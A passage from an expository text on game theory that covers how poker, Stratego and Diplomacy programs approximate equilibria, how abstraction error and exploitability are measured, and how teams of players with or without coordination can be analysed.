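The remaining error is the strategy's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can win from it beyond the value of the game. The coin game has a value of 0, so a guesser who always says heads has an exploitability of $0.75. Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986, so if the big blind is $10, a perfect opponent would win about one cent per hand on average.

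Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because even a perfect opponent could not be sure of beating their strategy over a lifetime of play. They chose their target by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about five big blinds (one standard deviation), so the lifetime average still varies by about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A perfect opponent who expects to win one thousandth per hand would therefore have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. Their calculation also proves that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

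The same approach cannot solve the no-limit game directly. Johanson calculated that standard CFR would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory for the $20,000 version (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). Programs for no-limit poker therefore start from a simplified game.

### Winning without a solution

A program can beat strong opponents and still be far from equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues compared earlier poker programs by how much a perfect opponent could win from them and by how much they lost in long matches against Cepheus. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

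| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

The poker program Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have won an average of 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it. Folding every hand would lose 750. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. A match against Cepheus can leave large weaknesses unexploited because Cepheus plays close to equilibrium and does not target its opponents' particular mistakes.

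In larger games, researchers can usually judge a program only by its match results. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. In 2022 DeepNash, a program by Perolat and colleagues, won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players online. It learned by playing itself, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy. The penalty stops play from circling around the equilibrium, which can happen in matching pennies. Once the strategy settles, it becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. This provably leads to an equilibrium in small games if each step is exact, but DeepNash uses a neural network to approximate the steps. Finding a best response in Stratego is also too hard for a computer, so nobody knows how exploitable DeepNash is.

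*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) went further with Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Before each move, it generates many guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out its options against them and adjusts its strategy toward the options that did well. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match was a better test than most because Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program would not adapt to his play and was paid extra for each win. Still, it shows only that one expert did not find a reliable way to win in 20 games.

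Similar methods work in faster games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program for a two-player strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

### Programs for six and seven players

With more than two players, a win is even weaker evidence that a program has found an equilibrium, since an equilibrium strategy would not guarantee a good result. The best-known case is Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019. Pluribus first used a form of CFR to learn a rough strategy for a simplified game, then improved on it during play by looking a few moves ahead and considering several ways each opponent might continue. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time,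 it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25.

Anthony and colleagues point out that six-player poker is less of a many-player game than it seems. Players often fold early until only two remain, and the rules forbid them to work together. Pluribus therefore did not have to face an alliance like the one B and C can form in the odd-one-out game.

Alliances are central to Diplomacy, where a player can rarely make progress without another player's support. Anthony and colleagues trained programs to play the version without negotiation, known as no-press. Their programs clearly beat earlier ones but remained fairly exploitable.

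*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) separates the effect of the game's size from that of the number of players by also studying a version with only France and Austria, on the same map and with the same rules. A program that learned only by playing itself became superhuman at this two-player version. In the seven-player game, the same approach produced a program that played in a style incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. This suggests that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and that a program can learn one that human players do not use.

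Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, addressed this by penalising their program for straying too far from a model of human play. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, used a similar approach in the full game, where players negotiate in private messages. It predicted the other players' moves, chose its own and used a language model to write messages that fitted its plans. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Cicero succeeded partly because it had learned how people play, so its results don't show that it would do as well among players with different habits.

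## Solving a game with simplified rules

When a game is too large to solve, analysts can solve a smaller version, called an abstraction, and use the answer in the original. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes three steps. The analyst first shrinks the game by merging positions or removing moves. A solver then looks for an equilibrium of the smaller game. Finally, the analyst translates that strategy into the original game, where an opponent may make moves that the smaller game left out.

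Games are also simplified for reasons other than size. Some solvers need a finite list of moves, so a game like billiards, where a player can aim at any angle, has to be simplified before they can solve it. Sandholm notes that every game model of a real situation omits something, so the same questions about simplification apply to models of markets and negotiations.

### Merging positions

Some merging loses no information that affects payoffs. Suppose the odd-one-out players show their coins openly, in turn. Swapping heads and tails changes no payoffs, so C needs to know only whether A and B match. This cuts C's information sets from four to two and C's strategies from 16 to four. Any equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original if the players apply the same rules to both faces. The original has other equilibria that the smaller game lacks, including some in which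 C's choice of whether A or B wins depends on the face A showed.

Suits in poker work in a similar way. There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards in hold'em, but before any shared card appears, only the ranks and whether the suits match matter, so the pairs can be merged into 169 kinds of hand. Once shared cards appear, a spade may be worth more than a heart because some of the shared cards are spades. Gilpin and Sandholm (2007) proved in *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games* that, for a class of card games, any Nash equilibrium of the merged game converts easily into one of the original. Such merging made it possible to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a research game with 3.1 billion positions.

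Larger games need more drastic simplification. Merging suits reduces the number of information sets in heads-up limit hold'em by a factor of only about 23. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* that researchers turned to lossy merging because such reductions were modest. Lossy merging treats hands as the same even when they differ in ways that matter.

The simplest lossy method groups hands by their average chance of winning. This puts a hand with a 50% chance of winning whatever cards come together with one that is equally likely to end up at 0% or 100%, because both average 50%. Averaging the squares of these chances separates them, giving 0.25 for the first hand and 0.5 for the second. Many poker programs have used the squared measure.

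A program can also save memory by discarding the history of a hand, which lets it make finer distinctions between current hands. According to Fu and colleagues, the leading method does this, and programs including Pluribus have used it. In their tests on a hold'em game, a grouping that kept the history consistently produced better strategies.

### Removing moves

A no-limit poker program may analyze only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Leaving out the other bets can give an opponent a profitable reply that the program never analyzed.

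In a simplified poker game, a bettor and a caller have each put one chip into the pot. The bettor is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand and knows which, but the caller doesn't. The bettor can check, which leads straight to a showdown, or bet 2 or 8 chips. The caller can then fold or match the bet.

Suppose an analyst removes the 8-chip bet. If the caller matches a 2-chip bet with probability c, a bluff earns the bettor an average of (1 − c) − 3c = 1 − 4c. Checking a losing hand earns −1. When c = ½, bluffing also earns −1, so it gains nothing over checking. A winning hand then earns the bettor an average of 2 and a losing hand −1, so the value of the smaller game is the overall average, 0.5.

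In the full game, the caller's strategy has no entry for a bet of 8. If the caller treats it as the nearest listed bet and matches it half the time, the bettor can bet 8 with every winning hand, winning 5 chips on average, and check every losing hand. Across all hands, the bettor averages 2 chips. A caller who knew about the larger bet would match it only one time in five and hold the bettor to an average of 0.8, which is the value of the full game. The exploitability of the solved strategy is therefore 1.2 chips per hand.

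Keeping the largest possible bet on the list prevents this mistake, but bets between the listed sizes still have to be translated into one of them. Suppose the list has bets of one pot and nine pots. An early rule compared ratios, so it treated any bet below three pots as a bet of one pot. An opponent with a winning hand could bet just under three pots and get a call half the time, when the right frequency is a quarter.

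Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, showed that earlier rules were highly exploitable and proposed a smoother one. If a bet of x pots falls between listed bets of s and t pots, the program treats it as s with probability

(t − x)(1 + s) / ((t − s)(1 + x))

and as t otherwise. For a bet of five pots, the formula gives a probability of 1/6 for one pot and 5/6 for nine. In the simplified hand, the right probability of calling a bet of x pots is 1/(1 + x), so the program calls with probability 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/6, exactly the right amount. Choosing between the listed bets with equal probability, because five is halfway between one and nine, would make it call 30% of the time.

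Most leading teams in the annual computer poker competition adopted this rule, but Sandholm still considered translation a significant weakness. In a longer hand, treating a bet as larger or smaller than it was also gives the program the wrong pot size.

### When a finer abstraction gives a worse strategy

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested whether a more detailed abstraction gives a better strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, whose deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets a private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. A pair wins, and otherwise the higher private card wins.

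The researchers solved the game with different limits on what each player could tell apart, then calculated exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from the first player's strategy in the full game. A limited player could tell only whether the shared card made a pair. The figures are in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| What the player could distinguish | What the opponent could distinguish | Exploitability |
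|---|---|---|
| everything | everything | 0 |
| all three private ranks | everything | 55 |
| no private ranks | everything | 219 |
| kings from other private cards | kings from other private cards | 272 |
| all three private ranks | all three private ranks | 360 |
| everything | all three private ranks | 491 |
| no private ranks | no private ranks | 756 |

When both sides could tell jacks from queens, the exploitability of the player's strategy rose from 272 to 360. Removing the limits on the player but not on the opponent raised it to 491. A player who could not tell private cards apart, but had prepared for an unrestricted opponent, was much less exploitable, at 219.

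Changing the allowed bet sizes gave similar results. In a no-limit version where the only bet was all-in, the exploitability was 238. Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised it to 373, but with four bet sizes it fell to 94.

Waugh and colleagues use a small zero-sum game to explain how this can happen. The numbers are Row's payoffs.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
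| **Top** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If Row chooses Bottom with probability p, Row's average payoffs against the four columns are 7, 2 + 8p, 8 − 3p and 6p. Row can guarantee an average of at most 5.33, by choosing p = 8/9, which makes the last two averages equal.

Suppose the abstraction includes only columns 1 and 2. Any p of at least 5/8 then guarantees 7 in the small game, so all these strategies are equilibrium strategies. In the full game they guarantee at least 3.75, and one of them is the true solution, p = 8/9. Adding column 3 leaves a single equilibrium strategy, p = 6/11, which guarantees 6.36 in the small game but earns only 3.27 against column 4. Row does better against column 3 by choosing Top more often, but does worse against column 4, which the small game still omits.

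In an exact equilibrium of a simplified game, the player's strategy is optimized against an opponent with the same limits. It may take risks that only a move missing from that game could punish, and giving the player more options can create more such risks. Waugh and colleagues proved that adding options can't make the player more vulnerable in a two-player zero-sum game if the opponent is unrestricted. The solver then maximizes the payoff the player is guaranteed against every possible reply, and extra options can't lower that maximum.

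Solving a game in which one side is unrestricted usually takes too many computing resources, but researchers found a way to do it for heads-up limit hold'em. They trained a restricted player against best responses from the full game. The resulting program, CFR-BR, was the least exploitable of the older programs that were compared with Cepheus.

A small game can also have several equilibria of very different quality. When the player in Leduc hold'em could distinguish everything but the opponent could not tell queens from kings, the solver returned a strategy with an exploitability of 346, while another equilibrium strategy of the same small game had an exploitability of 233.

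### Measuring the damage in full-sized poker

Leduc hold'em is tiny, so these reversals might have been rare in real poker. Checking this required computing exact best responses in heads-up limit hold'em, which would have taken ten years by direct calculation, even at three billion positions per second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster method, which follows the public events (the bets and shared cards) and evaluates all the private hands together at each point. The calculation took 76 days of processor time, or about one day on 72 processors.

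They measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 computer poker competition. It ranged from 135 to 422 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 for folding every hand. Match results were a poor guide to exploitability. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300. It beat one version of Hyperborean, whose exploitability was 135, by only 3 thousandths per hand, and PULPO, whose exploitability was 399, by only 9.

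In this game, Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands, and with each one, finer abstractions did give less exploitable strategies. But as the solver ran on an abstraction, exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even though the strategies were still getting closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game. This resembles overfitting in statistics, where a model fits its training data more and more closely but gets worse at predicting new data.

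Deliberately solving a slightly wrong game could improve the result. When the researchers increased the winner's payoffs by 7%, the exploitability of one strategy fell from 235 to 227. They suggested that the change might hide some of the errors from merging, but they had no firm explanation.

No-limit programs turned out to be much more exploitable. An exact best response can't be computed in practice for the no-limit game, so Lisý and Bowling (2017), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple exploiter with access to its opponent's strategy. The exploiter uses the opponent's actions so far to calculate how likely each opposing hand is. It then picks the action with the highest average payoff, assuming that nobody will bet again after the opponent's reply. An exact best response would win at least as much, so the exploiter's winnings are a lower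 bound on the opponent's exploitability.

The exploiter won between about 3.3 and 5.06 big blinds per hand from four competition programs, more than four times what they would have lost by always folding. Two of the programs, Slumbot and Act1, had come second and third in 2016, when Slumbot lost to the winner by only 0.012 big blinds per hand.

Merging cards appears to have caused most of these losses. The exploiter won 4,020 from Slumbot using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, which are almost always on a program's list. But a short list of bets also led to losses. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that merged no cards and considered only those four actions. A perfect opponent limited to the same actions could win 90 from it, while the exploiter won 2,403 by using other bet sizes.

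These figures are for an opponent who knows the program's whole strategy. A human player would have to find the weaknesses during play, which helps explain how programs could do well in matches despite them.

### Error bounds

The error from merging similar moves is easy to bound in a single-round game. If merging changes no payoff by more than δ, then no player can gain more than 2δ in the original game by deviating from an equilibrium of the merged game. For sequential games, the bound must also account for what each player knows and how likely each position is.

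*A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) limits how much a player could gain in the original game by switching away from a strategy computed in the smaller one. The limits apply to sequential games with any number of players, even when the solver finds only an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game. In that case, the gain is at most the solver's remaining error plus terms for the differences in payoffs and probabilities between the two games.

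They also show why similar payoffs are not enough. In a version of their example with dollar amounts, two players see a coin toss. The first chooses left or right, and the second then decides whether the first receives $100 or nothing. After heads, the second player earns one cent for awarding $100 if the first chose left, or nothing if the first chose right. After tails, the second player earns the cent for awarding nothing for left or $100 for right.

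Each payoff after heads is within a cent of the matching payoff after tails, but treating the two as the same can still hurt the first player, who averages $50 by ignoring the coin and can get $100 every time by using it. The second player has almost nothing at stake but decides the first player's result, much like a kingmaker.

An earlier paper, *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2015), gives bounds on the error from replacing a continuous range of moves, such as every possible price, with a few. Most error bounds for simplified games do not cover the strongest poker programs, because these programs group cards in ways that break the bounds' conditions. The most general result does cover them, but the analyst can calculate the error only for a particular strategy, after solving the small game. The bounds also mean less with three or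 more players, because a player who could gain only a little by changing strategy alone is still not guaranteed any particular payoff.

### Solving the current situation again

A program can use a rough strategy for the early part of a game and then compute a more detailed solution for the situation it reaches. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) found that this can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games, because the right play may depend on options the opponent has already passed up.

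The problem appears in the coin game, where an owner can either sell a coin or let a guesser name its face. Suppose the first solution has the owner playing heads and tails equally often. If the guesser solves the guessing stage again on that assumption, every answer has the same average payoff. The solver may then return "always say heads", and an owner who knew this could win an average of $0.75.

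A safer method adds a condition that the owner must not earn more from playing than in the first solution, which was $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails. If the guesser says heads with probability g, this requires

1 − 2g ≤ 0.50 and 2g − 1 ≤ −0.50.

Only g = ¼ meets both conditions, and it is also the equilibrium answer.

Solving again can also remove the need for translation, because when an opponent makes a bet the simplified game left out, the program can include that exact bet in the new calculation. Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus combined a simplified game with this kind of solving during play, and in 2017 it beat four leading professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. Two years earlier, the program Claudico had lost to professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

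### Fewer choices made by hand

Analysts can't easily tell which moves matter enough to keep until they have solved the game, but they can't solve it without removing moves. *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) describes this problem and presents a method that starts with a few moves and adds others while the solver is running. *RL-CFR* (2024) uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to improve the choice of moves.

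Removing dominated moves simplifies a game without creating false equilibria, since any equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the full game. A move is dominated if another is at least as good whatever the other players do. In three-player Kuhn poker, for example, a player who holds the ace never does better by folding than by calling. Searching for dominated moves by converting a sequential game into a payoff table can make the game exponentially larger. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that avoids this by working with actions directly.

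Other recent programs don't use a hand-made abstraction. Ataraxos and the 2026 program for Generals.io learned by playing the full game against themselves. A neural network replaces the table of strategies and can apply what it learned to new positions. The designers don't have to decide which positions count as similar, but the network may still treat important differences as minor.

### Short lists of strategies

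Analysts of markets and other complex settings often simplify differently, by choosing a short list of strategies and simulating different combinations of them. They put the average results in a payoff table, which they can analyse like any other. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes more than twenty years of this work. One study helped explain why a 2003 tournament for programs that managed supply chains was prone to ruinous price cutting.

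An equilibrium of this table may no longer be an equilibrium once players can use a strategy the table omits. Suppose an analyst of the odd-one-out game lists both faces for B and C but only heads for A. It is then an equilibrium for A to show heads while B and C show tails, since neither B nor C can gain by switching. If A can also show tails, A will switch and lose nothing instead of 2.

Analysts can look for such failures by extending the list. They find an equilibrium among the listed strategies, train a new strategy to do as well as possible against it, add that strategy to the list and repeat. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022), in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, note that the process can stop when no player could gain more than a set amount by switching to any other strategy in the full game. They also found that including even part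 of the order of moves in the model gives much more accurate payoff estimates from the same number of simulations.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wright, 2016) used learned strategies to check an earlier study, which had found equilibria among a small set of trading strategies in a simulated stock market. The market had 25 traders with their own reasons to buy or sell, and in some versions a market maker that profited by trading with both sides. Traders arrived at random times, saw the best available prices and could place an order for one share. The simulation set whether each visit was for buying or selling.

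Wright fixed the strategies of every other trader and let one trader learn by trial and error. To check the learning methods, Wright first tested them against strategies that were not in equilibrium, and they consistently found improvements. Against the equilibria, the learner's payoffs levelled off at or near what the listed strategies already earned. A better strategy could still exist, because the learner could not search every possibility, but this is good evidence that a trader had little to gain by changing strategy within the simulation's rules. When Wright also let the learner choose whether to buy or sell, it did better than the equilibrium strategies.

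## Treating a team as one player

Treating B and C as one player turns the odd-one-out game into a two-player game in which their team has four strategies. The table gives the team's total payoff, and A's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign.

| | Both show heads | B heads, C tails | B tails, C heads | Both show tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | 0 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| **A shows tails** | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

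The minimax theorem applies to this smaller game. If B and C toss one coin and both show the result, they average 1 between them whatever A shows. If A also tosses a coin, no strategy earns B and C more than 1 on average, so the value of the game to the team is 1. In the three-player game, every player averages 0 in every Nash equilibrium.

### When merging is exact

The answer found by treating B and C as one player holds for the real B and C if they share one payoff, can coordinate every choice and pool everything they know before choosing. They can then carry out any plan a single player could, and they have no reason to disagree about which plan is best. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) notes that a game between such a team and a single opponent reduces to an ordinary two-player zero-sum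 game if the teammates can communicate without restriction.

Even when players are merged, the payoff table grows with each teammate added. Three teammates with ten strategies each become one player with 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 strategies. But linear programming can solve a two-player zero-sum game with a table of that size, so merging is tempting even when a team only roughly meets the conditions.

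Whether players gain by forming a team depends on how everyone else responds. Two firms that merge can earn less than they did as rivals, even if the merged firm acts as one player.

### Teammates who cannot coordinate

Suppose B and C pool their winnings but have to toss separate coins. If B shows heads with probability b and C with probability c, the team averages

4bc − 3b − 3c + 2 when A shows heads, and 4bc − b − c when A shows tails.

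If B and C flip separate fair coins, the team averages 0 whether A shows heads or tails, and it cannot guarantee more. If b + c is at most 1, then 4bc ≤ (b + c)² ≤ b + c, so the team averages 0 or less when A shows tails. If b + c is more than 1, the same argument with the faces swapped shows that the team averages 0 or less when A shows heads. Treating B and C as one player therefore gives the team 1 per round, but without a shared coin they can guarantee only 0.

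*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced a solution for teams in this position. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the teammates randomize separately, using the mixed strategies that guarantee the team the highest average payoff, and the opponent replies so that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The team's payoff is the same in every such equilibrium, and no Nash equilibrium gives it more. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extended the existence proof to a wide class of games with infinitely many strategies.

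The minimax theorem does not apply to teams whose members choose separately. Farina (2021) shows this in *Correlated strategies and team coordination* with another coin game, in which two teammates win 1 from an opponent if all three coins match and nothing otherwise. The teammates can guarantee an average of ¼ by tossing separate coins. But if they know the opponent's probabilities, they can average at least ½ by both showing the face the opponent is more likely to show. The result depends on which side commits to a strategy first. In the odd-one-out game, the gap between the two results runs from 0 to 1.

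The same coin game has Nash equilibria that are worse for the team. In one, both teammates show heads and the opponent shows tails. The team wins nothing, but neither teammate can make all three coins match by switching alone. So players who have the same goal but never agree on their strategies can do much worse than the team-maxmin payoff.

### How much coordination is worth

Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, measured how much a team loses when its members choose separately by dividing what the team can guarantee with coordination by what it can guarantee without it. They call this ratio the price of uncorrelation. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and each of the n players, including the opponent, has m strategies, the ratio's highest possible value is m^(n−2).

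Suppose three teammates and an opponent each pick one of ten numbers, and the team wins 1 if all four numbers match. With a shared signal, the teammates can agree on a random number, which matches the opponent's one time in ten. Without one, each teammate has to use all ten numbers, because the opponent could safely pick any number that one of them avoided. Their best strategy is to pick each number with equal probability, and all three then match the opponent's number one time in a thousand. Treating teammates without a shared signal as one player would therefore overstate the team's value a hundredfold.

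The loss in a game of this size can't be worse than that. When the members choose separately, the first member can play each strategy as often as before, while the other two each choose with equal probability among the strategies they used when coordinating. Any combination that the coordinated team played with probability p then comes up with probability at least p × 1/10 × 1/10. Since no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least a hundredth of its coordinated average payoff, whatever the opponent does.

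In the odd-one-out game, on a scale from 0 to 1, the team can guarantee itself ⅔ with a shared coin and ⅓ without one. This ratio of 2 is the largest possible for two teammates with two strategies each.

In most games, teams lose much less from being unable to coordinate. Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs, 100 for each of many sizes, with up to four teammates. When two teammates had many strategies each, coordination raised the payoff the team could guarantee itself by only about 15% on average. Among the more structured games they tested, a model of firms that compete on price stood out because coordination seemed to matter more as the number of available prices grew.

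In some games, the maximum loss is also smaller because the opponent can do less damage. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) studies drivers who try to avoid inspectors. Suppose three drivers each choose one of ten roads, and the team pays 1 for every road it uses plus 100 if the inspector is on one of them. If the drivers travel together on a random road, they pay 1 + 100/10 = 11 on average. If they choose separately, they use an average of 2.71 different roads and pay 2.71 × 11, or about 30. The ratio is 2.71 instead of 100, and it can't grow faster than the number of drivers, because an inspector can make a road expensive but cannot close it. The opponent in the number game can leave the team with nothing.

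Teammates may also be able to coordinate without exchanging messages during the game. Farina points out that they could agree in advance on a rule for turning the time on a common clock into the same random choice, as long as the opponent does not know the rule.

### Finding the best separate strategies

The calculation is harder when the teammates choose separately. The team's average payoff again contains products of probabilities, and the best strategies can require irrational probabilities even with two teammates and three different payoffs. Finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard. Basilico and colleagues tested a general optimization program with a limit of one hour per game. It usually found the exact answer for two teammates with up to 15 strategies each, but with three or four teammates it could handle only five strategies each.

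Basilico and colleagues got good results in larger games by improving one teammate's strategy at a time. With the other teammates' strategies fixed, linear programming finds the best strategy for the remaining one, and the team's guaranteed payoff never falls at any step. The method can get stuck, so they ran it from many starting points. In Farina's coin game, for example, if both teammates start by always showing heads, the guaranteed payoff is 0 and neither teammate can raise it alone.

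Finding any approximate Nash equilibrium of a team game is easier. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for CLS, a family of problems inside PPAD in which each step of a search also improves some score. Their method takes a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, so it is fast for any fixed ε. No such method is likely to exist for games in general. But the equilibrium their method finds may be a poor one for the team, like the one in which both teammates show heads and win nothing.

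### Teammates who know different things

Teammates who have agreed on everything beforehand still cannot always be treated as one player, because they may see different things during play. In the odd-one-out game, for example, B might see A's coin before choosing while C does not.

If B can tell C what A showed, B and C both show the other face and win 2 every round. If they can only plan ahead, they can secretly toss a coin before the round to decide C's face, and B shows the same face. They win 2 if A's face is different and nothing if it is the same, for an average of 1, which they could have earned without looking at A's coin. If they have no shared signal, C can toss a coin that B doesn't see, while B shows whichever face A did not. They then win 2 half the time and lose 1 half the time, for an average of ½.

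| What B and C can share | Guarantee if B cannot see A's coin | Guarantee if B sees A's coin |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | ½ |
| a plan and a random signal, beforehand | 1 | 1 |
| everything, during play | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary merged player would see A's coin, place both of the team's coins and win 2. For a team that can only plan ahead, the analyst has to model a player who sees A's coin, places B's coin and then forgets what A showed before placing C's. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2026) describes this equivalence in general. A team that can talk throughout the game is like one player with a perfect memory, and a team that can talk only beforehand is like one player who forgets.

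Bridge partners are in this position. They can agree in advance on what their bids will mean, but once they have their cards they can inform each other only through bids and plays that everyone sees. The same applies to poker players who secretly work together.

Forgetting makes a game harder to solve. The guarantees of standard methods for two-player poker, including CFR, rely on players remembering what they have seen and done. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best plan for a team that coordinates beforehand is NP-hard, though fast methods exist when the teammates' information differs only a little.

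One way to avoid the forgetting is to replace the team with a coordinator who knows only what every teammate knows. The coordinator cannot see a teammate's card, so it gives an instruction for each card the teammate might hold. With ten possible cards and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of instructions. If two teammates act one after the other, there are about a million combinations before the opponent moves again.

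*Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) describes a smaller conversion, which adds a branch for each card a teammate might hold and then has the coordinator choose a single action. Its formula for how the game grows gives 324 combinations in the same example. On small versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, this conversion was 183 to 694 times as fast as the previous best one. Since the general problem is NP-hard, such a conversion is unlikely to make every team game easy to solve.

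### Teammates with different interests

Research on team games usually assumes that all teammates get the same payoff. Zhang traces this assumption to the economist Jacob Marschak, whose theory of teams set aside differences between members to keep the analysis simple. Real allies often have different goals. At the 2023 UN climate conference, for example, oil-producing countries opposed plans to phase out fossil fuels, while most other countries supported the plans.

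Zhang uses the game of chicken to show what can go wrong. Two teammates each choose whether to hold back or dare. Their opponent has one action that is always best, so only the teammates' choices matter. In each pair of payoffs, the first teammate's is listed first.

| | Second holds back | Second dares |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

An analyst who wants to treat the two teammates as one player might replace each teammate's payoff with the average of the two. When one dares and the other holds back, each then gets 4.5. Holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other teammate does, so the only equilibrium is for both to hold back, for a total of 12. With the real payoffs this is not an equilibrium, because each can get 7 instead of 6 by daring when the other holds back.

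The team's loss depends on how many teammates then switch to daring. Zhang assumes that both switch at the same time, which leaves them with 0. If only one switches, the total is 9, and play stops there because the other teammate gets 2 by holding back and would get 0 by daring.

A referee could help the teammates earn more than 9 together. Suppose that half the time the referee tells both to hold back, and the rest of the time tells one to dare and the other to hold back, picking each teammate to dare equally often. Each hears only their own instruction. A teammate told to dare knows that the other is holding back, so obeying earns 7 instead of 6. A teammate told to hold back knows there is a ⅔ chance that the other is holding back too. Obeying then earns ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 4.67 on average, and daring earns ⅔ × 7 = 4.67, so neither gains by disobeying. Their combined payoff averages 10.5.

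Zhang calls an arrangement like this a co-opetition equilibrium if the opponent also plays a best reply. The "price of ignoring heterogeneity" is the gap between what the team gets from the best such arrangement and what it gets after abandoning the merged plan. In the game of chicken, the gap is 10.5 if both teammates dare and 1.5 if only one does.

Zhang also proves that this loss can grow without limit, using games in which a teammate who dares alone gets m, the other gets m − 5, and they each get m − 1 if both hold back. The proof again assumes that both defect together. If only one defects, the team gets 2m − 5, which is only 3 less than the 2m − 2 it gets when both hold back, however large m is. The example shows that the merged plan is unstable, but the losses are large only if both teammates defect without seeing or anticipating each other's change.

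Allowing teammates to have different interests brings back much of the difficulty that merging them into one player was supposed to remove. Finding a co-opetition equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and finding the one with the highest total payoff for the team is NP-hard. Zhang identifies a class of zero-sum games in which linear programming finds this highest-total equilibrium quickly. The class includes the zero-sum games where teammates have identical payoffs.

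Players with different interests can sometimes still be analyzed as one. In the odd-one-out game, B and C can act as one player even if each keeps their own winnings, because neither would gain by breaking an agreement to copy a shared coin.

### Why a merger can lose money

Economists often study a merger by replacing the merging firms with a single player. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that this change can lower the firms' joint profit in a standard Cournot model, where firms that sell the same product choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

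The smallest useful case has three equal firms, as in the lecture *Horizontal Merger Paradox* (Dunaway, 2017). In suitable units, the margin (price minus the cost of producing one unit) is 1 − Q, where Q is total output. A firm that produces q while its rivals produce R earns q(1 − R − q), which is highest when q = (1 − R)/2. Since the three firms are equal, R = 2q, so each produces ¼. The margin is also ¼, and each firm earns 1/16.

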